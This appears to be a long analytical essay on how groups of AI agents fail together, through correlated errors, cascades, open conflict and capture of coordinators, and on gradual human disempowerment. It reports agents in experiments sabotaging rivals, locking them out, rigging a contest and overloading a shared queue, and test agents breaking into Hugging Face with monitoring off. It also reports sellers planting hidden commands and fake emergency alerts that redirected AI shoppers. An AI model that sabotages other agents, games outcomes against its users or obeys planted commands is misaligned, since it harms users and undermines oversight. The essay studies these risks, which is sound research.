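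Suppose the nine owners who shared a fishery in the earlier calculation, with 72 boats and a stock of 28,000 tonnes, agree to keep only 40 boats. In the first year, the catch falls by 44 per cent, from 20,160 to 11,200 tonnes, and fish become more expensive. A program that looked for signs of a cartel would find competitors who had agreed to cut output and had raised the price. Once the stock recovers, however, the yearly catch is 24,000 tonnes, 19 per cent more than before the agreement. Penalising the owners in the first year would keep the fishery overfished.

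The contracts and mediators that helped models cooperate in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments can also help competing sellers collude. A contract that rewards sellers for high prices creates a cartel, and a mediator that sets everyone's price is a shared pricing service. An AI agent trained to refuse all such arrangements would be safer in a market but useless for negotiating a fishing catch limit.

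A rule could instead ban coordination on prices and permit it on other matters, such as warnings about fraud. That would handle many ordinary cases, but not the fishery, where any effective limit on the catch also affects the price. American law makes an exception for fishers. The Fishermen's Collective Marketing Act of 1934 lets them form associations to catch and sell fish together, and allows the government to intervene if an association raises prices unduly.

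## Failures of coordination: identical choices, cascades and conflict

When copies of one language model settle on the same high price, their owners make money. In other settings, the same tendency to choose alike can harm everyone involved, including the owners. Correlated failure occurs when many agents make the same mistake at the same time because they have the same design or face the same signal. If 1,000 AI agents share a blind spot, they may all make the same mistake on the same afternoon, and people who planned for a few mistakes at a time will have to deal with hundreds.

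### A thousand agents and ten mistakes

Suppose each of 1,000 agents makes a mistake on 1 per cent of days. There will be 10 mistakes a day on average, however similar the agents are. Similarity affects how far the daily number strays from that average, which statisticians measure with the standard deviation:

standard deviation = √(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ])

Here N is the number of agents and p is each agent's chance of a mistake. The correlation ρ between any two agents' mistakes is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they always occur together.

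1. If the agents are independent, ρ is 0 and the square bracket equals 1. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.
2. If ρ is 0.1, the square bracket equals 1 + 999 × 0.1, or 100.9. The standard deviation is √(9.9 × 100.9), or about 32.

If a help desk can deal with 20 mistakes a day, it would fall behind on fewer than one day in 500 with independent agents. With a correlation of 0.1, there could be no mistakes for ten days and about 110 on the eleventh. Or there could be about 9 on most days and, one day in a thousand, a mistake by every agent. Both patterns have nearly the same average and the same correlation, so the correlation alone isn't enough to predict how bad the worst day will be.

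Independent mistakes average out as the number of agents grows, but correlated ones don't. If a million agents make an average of 10,000 mistakes a day, the standard deviation is about 100 when the agents are independent, which hardly matters, and more than 31,000 when the correlation is 0.1. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, similarly argue that in finance, when many agents run on one AI model, the model is a common risk that adding more agents can't reduce. For N agents with correlation ρ, Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives the effective number of independent decision-makers as N / [1 + (N − 1) × ρ], which is about 10 for 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.1.

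### Robotaxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car would also ask a remote human to confirm that it could go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's public explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge of these requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

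Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual number, and about an hour later the company suspended its service. During the outage, its cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and in over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Some cars must have stopped more than once, but news reports and city officials later described the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

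A help desk that copes easily with independent requests can fail when many arrive at once. By March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Suppose each car needs one minute of help every two hours. On average, 25 operators are then busy, and if the cars ask independently, the number will almost never exceed 45. But if 829 cars in one city ask at the same moment, the last one gets its answer after about 12 minutes, even with all 70 operators on duty and no requests from other cities.

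Pictures also showed the waiting robotaxis blocking one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Smith also speculates that a badly managed queue of requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

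At least three of the stopped cars obstructed emergency services, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a city hearing. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January a Waymo representative had told the regulator only of a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed first responders.

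Waymo and its critics broadly agree about the backlog but disagree about whether the company should have been ready for it. Waymo calls the blackout a novel challenge. It says it has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell cars they are in a blackout area, so that they send fewer requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to make sure companies have backup remote staff for such failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

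The critics are more convincing, because San Francisco is prone to earthquakes and a large blackout there is foreseeable. By the company's account, it introduced the confirmation requests early on, when it had fewer cars, "out of an abundance of caution". The more general lesson is that a sensible precaution for one car can be dangerous for many. Asking before crossing a dark junction became dangerous only when hundreds of cars did it at once and depended on the same people for an answer.

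Seven months later, Waymo's cars got stuck again for a different reason. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic trapped dozens of them in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, and tow trucks had to remove some that had run out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people in the area also lost phone service. Koopman told the station that a car without communications can't get help, and that even with working communications, a few dozen assistants couldn't free 100 cars at once.

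Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion", and traffic was heavy because more visitors than expected had come to the city, many in their own cars (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*). Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, wrote a letter blaming Waymo's cars for several of the obstructions. It isn't clear how much shorter the jam would have been without the robotaxis.

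An advantage of identical cars is that a company can correct a mistake in its whole fleet within days, which nobody can do with human drivers. But the updates for dark traffic lights couldn't help with blocked roads and failing phone networks. Each correction covers a cause the company already knows about, and every car has the same weakness until the company corrects it.

### When selling leads to more selling

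The jams in San Francisco began with a shared signal, the dark traffic lights, and then grew because stuck cars blocked other cars. The second stage is a cascade, in which some agents' actions change the conditions for the rest, who respond in a way that makes things worse. A cascade can happen even when the agents are very different.

On 6 May 2010, in what is known as the flash crash, American share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. US regulators concluded that it started in a nervous market when a large investment firm used a program to sell a huge number of futures contracts, whose value follows share prices. The program sold faster when more contracts had recently changed hands, regardless of the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the number of trades and made the first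 program sell even faster. A five-second pause in trading stopped the fall in futures prices.

Researchers still argue about how much each program contributed, but the programs clearly followed different rules. The seller's rule was reasonable on its own, since a firm that wants to avoid moving the price should sell more when the market is busy. It failed because its designers treated heavy trading as a sign of willing buyers, when other programs could trade heavily without keeping the contracts they bought.

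Kohli simulated a market of 20 large American shares, based on real returns from 1990 to 2022, to test whether AI assistants that manage people's savings could cause something similar. The assistants form views about the shares, and many also follow automatic rules to protect their clients. One rule sells shares when prices swing more widely, and another halves a client's holdings after a loss of 15 per cent. Each sale pushes prices down and makes them swing more, which can trigger the same rules for other clients.

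Kohli measures the damage by the price fall that the assistants' own trading causes in a bad week, meaning a fall that only 1 per cent of five-day periods exceed. This fall was 0.62 per cent when the assistants managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they managed 5 per cent, and 2.16 per cent when they managed 15 per cent. These falls were roughly one and a half to two times as large as those under an older kind of automated adviser, which held the same views but reviewed each client only once a month.

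The effects were larger in a replay of real crashes. In early 2020 the 20 shares fell by 39.7 per cent, and assistants managing a tenth of the market would have added another 8.6 percentage points to the fall. In the replay of the slower 2008 crash, the assistants sold early and bought again before the lowest point, which was slightly higher than in the real crash. The assistants barely changed the market's usual volatility, so an official who watched only that measure would have missed the danger.

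These numbers depend heavily on rules Kohli chose, since nobody yet has data on how such assistants trade as a group. The simulated assistants are simple programs, not language models. A real assistant might recognise a panic and advise its client to wait, or it might read the same alarming news as every other assistant and sell sooner.

Language models have often failed to coordinate in tests. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had fifteen copies of a model play the depositors of a bank. The bank would survive if enough of them left their money in. Withdrawals drew down its cash, and once that ran out it had to sell assets at a loss. The depositors could see the bank's overall finances from the previous round but couldn't talk to each other. The bank failed in 77 per cent of the runs. In a second game, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans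 to a borrower whose assets would pay off later, and the borrower defaulted 83 per cent of the time.

These games resemble the Stag Hunt, since fear that the others will pull out is enough to ruin everyone. Fu and colleagues tested seven leading models from six families, and the bank failed every time with four of the models. They chose the bank's finances so that the outcome depended on the depositors' decisions, so the 77 per cent figure is not a forecast for real banks.

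The way the simulation chose actions may also have made runs more likely. Each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used that probability to decide at random whether it withdrew. A depositor that reported only 10 per cent in each of the twelve rounds would still have a 72 per cent chance of withdrawing at least once. People start bank runs too. Fu and colleagues note that depositors at Silicon Valley Bank asked for more than $40 billion in a single day in March 2023.

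### Copies of one model

The experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026, which included the pricing game, show how alike AI agents can be. In another of them, 30 agents with the same underlying model started to build a video game at the same moment, and 18 gave their own branch of the code the same name. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

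Unlike duplicate titles, duplicate demands on a shared system cause harm. In another experiment, agents with no way to coordinate had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,000 requests.

The agents' similar design probably explains only part of this failure. Asking more often helps each agent get ahead of the rest but makes the queue worse for everyone, so a mixed group of self-interested agents might have flooded it too. Similarity makes the flooding happen faster. People who share an overloaded booking system discover such tricks one by one, which gives its owner time to react, but these agents all seem to have found the same trick quickly.

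Agents can also fail by agreeing too readily. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and these were decisive for the better one. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, because the facts they shared were misleading. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

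Human committees make this mistake too, as Anthropic notes. The mistake still weakens an argument for using groups of agents as a safeguard. A hospital might have four agents review each treatment plan so that one will catch what the others miss. But in these experiments, groups of agents running most of the models didn't use information that only one member had.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

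Anthropic also studied open conflict by giving three agents running the same model access to one computer and telling each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The agents did not know about one another at first, and at most one could succeed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They locked one another out of the computer, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own programs as a rival's.

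| Model | How the runs ended (120 per model) |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce |

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their hostile programs and asked a person to step in. Mythos 5 was among the newest models tested, so the trend is encouraging. But the 98 per cent figure describes only how the runs ended. Some Mythos 5 agents locked the others out before making peace, and a real business could have lost work during those lockouts.

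Some of the peaceful settlements may not have served the users' interests. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust planned to propose measures that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for. Their users might have preferred that to a fight, but they might also have wanted to choose the language themselves.

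All the agents in these experiments were Claude models, and in each conflict all three were copies of the same model. The experiments therefore can't show whether Mythos 5 would reach a truce with an older model that kept fighting, or with another company's agent. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, because they will have different instructions and histories.

### Whether safe agents make a safe group

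A developer usually tests an agent alone, but 1,000 copies of a safe agent may be unsafe together. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) argues more generally that good behaviour by the parts of a system doesn't always produce good behaviour by the whole. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) makes the same argument about properties such as whether people can monitor or correct an agent.

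How far the reasoning fails depends on the kind of safety rule. If no agent ever deletes another's files, no group of such agents will either, because the rule concerns what each agent does. But other rules limit a total, and nobody can tell from one car whether too many cars are waiting for the same operators, or from one depositor whether the bank will run out of cash. The robotaxis and the depositors each acted cautiously, and the harm came from how many did so at once.

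The sabotage among Anthropic's agents fits this argument less well. Disguising a program as a rival's is bad behaviour by an individual agent, so these agents were arguably never safe. But a developer who tested each agent alone would probably have missed the problem, because there would have been no rival to sabotage. A developer can add other agents to the test, as Melting Pot does. The results then apply to the kinds of agents in the test, and a company can't know in advance which others its agents will meet.

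In a July 2026 incident often cited as evidence on this question, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anderson reports that the agents coordinated in ways OpenAI hadn't intended, and that some cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. But OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse. The agents that joined in were also probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they were hardly safe on their own.

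### Diversity, pacing and better models

One could reply that these failures are temporary, because companies could use a wider variety of models, slow their agents down, or wait for better ones.

Using a variety of models helps most when only one of them goes wrong. Kohli simulated a company whose assistants misread the news for five days. The error lowered the market by up to 1.05 per cent if the company served about 80 per cent of clients, and by 0.19 per cent if it was one of ten equal companies. But when every company's assistants misread the news in the same way, having ten companies made no difference.

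Models from different companies often agree. Kohli cites research in which two leading models' readings of the mood in financial news had a correlation of 0.78. Kohli calculates that, at the market shares of September 2026, the views of all the assistants together vary about as much as those of two independent investors. Splitting the market among a very large number of companies would raise this only to the equivalent of 3.5 independent investors.

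The next table gives Kohli's results for how each of several remedies changed the size of the fall in a bad week, with assistants managing 5 per cent of the market.

| Remedy | Change in the market-wide fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal companies instead of one dominant one | No detectable effect |
| Spreading each sale over five days | −24% |
| Varying the rules that trigger sales | −52% |
| Both of the last two, with a cap on daily trading | −63% |

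The result in the first row follows from the automatic rules, which cause most of the selling and are the same for every company's assistants in the simulation. Adding companies therefore doesn't change the main cause of the selling. Having more companies would help if they wrote different rules, as real competitors might. Still, the result is a useful warning to a regulator who counts companies, because the causes of the agents' actions need to vary.

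Variety can also do harm. Hammond and colleagues' two driving models blocked an ambulance because they followed different conventions. It makes sense for robotaxis in a fleet to wait different lengths of time before asking for help, but they should all pull over to the same side of the road.

Slowing agents down worked fairly well in Kohli's market, and clients lost nothing measurable on average. But Kohli tested this only with every assistant waiting. A client whose assistant sold at once while the others waited might get a better price, so each client could be tempted to break the rule, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. On the road, waiting was the problem, because an ambulance crew behind a stationary robotaxi needs it to decide faster.

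Fu and colleagues tested another kind of restraint by letting depositors commit not to withdraw for a while. When depositors could form their own coalition, and leave it with advance notice, the bank failed in 26 per cent of runs instead of 77 per cent. In the lending game, lenders did better when the borrower organised the agreement. In both games it mattered that many agents signed up early, before the first withdrawals or repayments had weakened the bank or the borrower. The simulation enforced every promise, whereas real depositors would need a court or a bank to do that.

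The evidence that better models reduce these failures is more mixed. Mythos 5 did much better than the others at reaching truces and using facts that only one member held. The video game project also showed some progress. Older models' code changes often clashed, and agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by working on separate files. Sonnet 5 was the only model tested that shared files extensively and still got most of its changes accepted. But the bank experiments used seven leading models, and most of their banks failed.

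*Ex Machina* studies AI investors that can withdraw from a shared fund. Programs trained by Q-learning withdrew too early, which made the fund more fragile. Language models behaved more as economic theory predicts, but they held different beliefs about the situation, which made coordination harder.

Better models may also behave more alike. Kohli cites research that found more strongly correlated behaviour among more capable models. Suppose the error rate of the 1,000 agents halves, from 1 to 0.5 per cent, while the correlation rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The average falls from 10 mistakes a day to 5, but the standard deviation rises from about 32 to about 39. Instead of making 110 mistakes every eleventh day, the agents could make none for two months and then about 300 in one day.

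## Capture: who gains from the coordinator

A coordinator could prevent some of these failures, for example by spacing out the requests from a robotaxi fleet or the share sales of thousands of AI assistants. To do so, it would need power over everyone it coordinates, and whoever runs it could use that power for other purposes. Capture occurs when those who run or influence a coordinating system turn it to their own benefit, at the expense of those it is meant to serve.

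Other problems can look like capture from outside. Suppose a city hires a company to control its traffic lights, and drivers start to get stuck outside a shopping centre. The delay is an error if a faulty sensor caused it, but capture if the shopping centre paid the company to keep the lights red. A company that charges the city a high fee for good work is making an ordinary profit, and two companies that agree not to underbid each other for the contract are colluding.

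Capture differs from error mainly in intent. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, two Harvard scholars, define regulatory capture as a consistent shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards an industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). Intent is hard to prove, especially when a neural network times the traffic lights. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests comparing what regulators do with what the law intended, and describes capture as a spectrum from weak to strong. The same comparison works for coordinators. A city's contractor who makes money from a public road may have captured it, but an owner who makes money from a private road built for that purpose has not.

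### Stigler's theory of regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Governments can force people to pay and obey, which no company can do, so companies want to use that power. According to Stigler, they seek subsidies, barriers to new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices. When he wrote, for example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

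Voters put up with this because each of them loses little. Stigler reported that limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, although the oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But refiners preferred the limits because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. With a population of about 200 million, the limits cost each person around $25 a year, too little to justify spending a day studying oil policy, while the few refiners gained enough to justify a great deal of lobbying.

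Stigler's explanation of why capture is possible has held up better than his overstated claim that it is the rule. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the United States removed many of the controls on airlines and trucking within a few years of his article, and that industries have often fought new regulations and lost. They also question his evidence. Stigler found that states with longer rail journeys allowed heavier trucks, and inferred that railways there had less reason to object. But such states may also have had fewer people, which makes heavy trucks less dangerous, so the looser limits could have served the public. Moss and Carpenter likewise reject the old view that powerful firms inevitably buy their regulators.

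### Who keeps the time that a toll saves

In the earlier example of two roads, every driver takes the narrow road and the trip lasts an hour. If half of them took the wide road instead, the average trip would last 45 minutes. Suppose an operator charges a toll on the narrow road that drivers consider as bad as p hours of delay.

1. Drivers spread out until both roads are equally costly. The wide road costs 1 hour and the narrow road costs x + p, where x is the share of drivers on it. So x = 1 − p.
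2. The operator's revenue, averaged over all drivers, is p × x, or p × (1 − p).
3. The average trip takes (1 − x) + x² hours, which equals 1 − p × (1 − p).
4. The revenue therefore equals the time saved, whatever the toll. Both are greatest when p is 1/2, which saves a quarter of an hour per driver and earns the operator exactly that much.

A planner who wanted the shortest trips and an owner who wanted the most money would set the same toll, so no one could tell from traffic data which of them was in charge.

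An owner who also controls the wide road can earn even more by slowing it. If they raise its travel time from 60 to 72 minutes, say with badly timed lights, drivers will pay more to avoid it, and the most profitable toll rises to 36 minutes' worth. The table gives all tolls and refunds in minutes.

| | Average trip | Total cost to each driver | Operator keeps, per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 60 | 60 | 0 |
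| Best toll, revenue kept | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Best toll, revenue shared equally among drivers | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Wide road slowed, revenue kept | 50.4 | 72 | 21.6 |

An efficient system can therefore benefit only its operator. In the second row, drivers are no worse off than before, so whether it counts as capture depends on what the toll was for. The last row is capture on any reasonable view of a public road, because every driver loses. Yet a report on travel times would show a 16 per cent improvement over no toll.

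Real tolls also raise a lot of money compared with the benefit they create. *Evaluating congestion pricing schemes using agent-based passenger and freight microsimulation* (2023) cites an estimate that the net benefit of Stockholm's congestion charge was 32 per cent of its revenue. In its own simulations of three charging schemes, travellers and freight operators paid more in tolls than their saved time was worth, so they lost unless the revenue came back to them in some form. However, when people value their time differently, those in a hurry gain more from a clear road, and other research the paper cites finds that most travellers can benefit even without refunds. The gains may still go mainly to the rich. *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (2021) notes that poorer drivers tend to avoid tolled roads and end up with very long trips, and studies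 refunds as a remedy.

### Does better coordination raise the stakes?

The toll example suggests a more general argument:

1. Solving a social dilemma takes power over many agents' choices.
2. Whoever has that power can redirect the gains.
3. The people affected often can't see how the system works, or can't leave it.
4. So the better a system coordinates people, the more it matters who controls it.

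Cooperation requires power in a Prisoner's Dilemma, though less so in a Stag Hunt. Even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, one person or company doesn't have to hold all of it; the fishers of Alanya, for example, shared it among themselves.

The more discretion a coordinator has over people's choices, the more it can decide who gains. An official who must set the same toll for everyone can't give a friend a discount, but the manager who gave each player a separate number of flowers could have favoured anyone. Limits on discretion protect users less from an operator who keeps the gains than from favouritism, since a single toll was enough to take everything the two roads saved.

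The claim that people can't see or leave the system is the easiest to attack, because there are several ways to make it false.

**Competition.** Rival coordinators might have to share the gains to keep their users, but they may also coordinate less well, as with the competing route planners studied by Wang and Anastasopoulos. In that network, a trip costs 1.5 without any planner, 1.25 with one, and about 1.39 with eight. If the city made one company's system compulsory and the company charged a fee worth 0.25, a trip would cost drivers 1.5 again. If eight companies competed their fees down to almost nothing, it would cost about 1.39, so drivers would be better off even though the routing was less efficient. Competition is harder to keep up in a marketplace, where buyers go to the site with the most sellers and sellers go to the site with the most buyers.

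**Public ownership.** A city that runs its own tolls can spend the revenue on buses, and voters can remove the people in charge. But Stigler's examples of capture were all public bodies. A ministry can favour established firms or loyal districts, and people can't leave a country as easily as they can stop using a private app.

**Transparency.** A published rule lets people check what the coordinator is doing, and players of the flower game found a short formula easier to understand than an AI manager. But the oil import limits were also public, and they survived because so few people had a reason to study them. Openness probably works best when an organised group, such as a drivers' association, will read the published rules.

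**Exit.** In the second row of the table, drivers could always take the wide road for free, which kept them from losing anything but didn't get them any of the gain. In the last row, the operator had made the alternative worse, so being able to leave no longer protected drivers from a loss.

So the argument holds where a coordinator has no serious rivals and can affect the alternatives, but it is much weaker where people can run the system themselves or easily switch to another.

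### Operators that favour their own products

An operator can also profit by steering people towards its own products, a practice competition lawyers call self-preferencing. In the early 1980s, American Airlines supplied travel agents with a booking system, Sabre, that listed many airlines' flights but placed American's nearer the top. Agents mostly booked from the first screen. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler had criticised for keeping new airlines out, banned biased displays in 1984.

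In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own price-comparison service prominently in search results and demoting rival services. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on the fourth page. Google argued that its design served shoppers, but the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. The owner's product may rank high because it is the best one, so a high position doesn't prove capture. Better evidence would be that users would change the ranking if they knew how it worked.

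AI assistants could make such steering harder to notice. An assistant that books a hotel room may show the user only one option, while a search page lists several. Suppose two equally good rooms cost $100 and $110, and the more expensive hotel pays an $8 commission to the company that runs the assistant. If the assistant books that hotel, the user pays $10 more and never learns about the cheaper room. Human brokers paid by commission have the same conflict of interest. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and said they would not influence its answers, but users can't easily check that claim.

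### Outsiders who feed the system false signals

Outsiders can exploit a coordinator if they can fake the information it relies on. In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video of a handcart holding 99 phones, all running Google Maps. As Weckert pulled the cart slowly down almost empty streets, the map marked them in red as congested. A navigation app that used this false data would send drivers elsewhere, so residents who wanted a quiet street could try the same trick. Weckert himself gained only attention, and the video doesn't show how many drivers changed their route.

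Sellers have a stronger motive. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market built mainly by Microsoft researchers, in which AI assistants order meals or hire builders for customers by talking to the businesses' own agents. In one set of tests, a business put false material in its description:

- invented awards, such as a Michelin listing
- invented customer reviews
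- warnings that its competitors might cause food poisoning
- hidden commands telling assistants to choose it, in some cases with a fake emergency alert about an E. coli outbreak at a rival

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the fake emergency sometimes worked on Gemini. The commands often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models. Invented awards and reviews also won business from the small models. These models are more than a year old, so current ones may resist better, but sellers can come up with better tricks.

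The same experiments revealed a weakness that can be exploited without lying. In 60 to 100 per cent of cases, assistants chose the first offer they received, and they almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues found that being first gave an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though this fell to 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 was hiring builders. Even Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to deceive, always took the first offer in some tests. A marketplace owner could profit from this by selling some businesses a slightly faster connection.

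A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, but offers in a large market are rarely equal. When Bansal and colleagues gave assistants 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect this was partly because the assistants accepted poor early offers too quickly.

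### Users with stronger agents

Some users may gain at others' expense because they have better assistants. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, cite preliminary research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They expect this advantage to matter more than a person's skill at haggling does today, because assistants could negotiate far more often than people. They compare this to high-frequency trading, in which programs trade shares within fractions of a second.

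Suppose a top assistant costs $5,000 a year and saves its user 3 per cent on every purchase. It would save $12,000 for a household that spends $400,000 a year and $1,200 for one that spends $40,000, so only the richer household would buy it. When a buyer and a seller both use assistants to bargain over a used car, the one with the stronger assistant gains partly at the other's expense.

A good lawyer gives a client a similar advantage, and we don't usually call that capturing the court. Unequal agents come closer to capture when a system is supposed to treat everyone equally. If a city gives out nursery places through an online queue, an agent that submits 30 requests a second can take a place from a parent typing by hand. Cheap assistants could also reduce inequality, for instance by helping tenants who can't afford a lawyer. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much better the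 best assistants remain than the affordable ones.

### Gradual disempowerment

In all of these cases, some person or company gains control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people as a whole could lose control to AI systems, without any sudden takeover and without any AI system plotting one. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting, buying and striking.
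2. These systems also serve people because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
3. As AI does more of the work, that need shrinks. A strike has little force if AI can do the job, and a state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
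5. People could end up unable to influence what happens to them, or even to afford land, energy and food.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, wages make up about 60 per cent of US output and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so most of the economy currently depends on people as workers or customers. The researchers distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

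This wouldn't count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because nobody has to intend it. It is closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm saves money by replacing its own staff, and a firm that holds back may lose to one that doesn't, but all firms need customers who earn wages.

States that live on oil revenue offer a rough test of the claim about taxes. Many are autocracies that give their citizens little say, which fits the claim. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that good institutions, if already in place, can survive a state's loss of dependence on its citizens' taxes, at least while the state still needs its people for other things.

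Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People also respond to what they expect, as depositors do to rumours about a bank, and they could organise against AI long before it replaced them, which might reverse or stop the process. The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to overcome resistance. But they don't explain why companies would usually win. Jedlička's alternative isn't reassuring either, because it includes major social conflict set off by the mere expectation of very powerful AI.

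Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, raised a more empirical doubt in an October lecture, which The Harvard Crimson covered in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball said that many people in the industry consider human disempowerment inevitable, but that they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on the lecture, Ball presents this as a personal view and not necessarily OpenAI's.

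The employment figures count against a rapid version of the story but hardly against a gradual one. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks and collapse only shortly before it can do every task. Both sides would therefore expect healthy wages today. Ball conceded that the situation would change if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete those run by people.

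### The November 2026 dispute

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer than people. Mills also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. But Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

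Rival executives had been publicly arguing the opposite, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said people should have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

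Amodei responded the same day in a post that called the suggestion "absurd" and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern but thinks it should often carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

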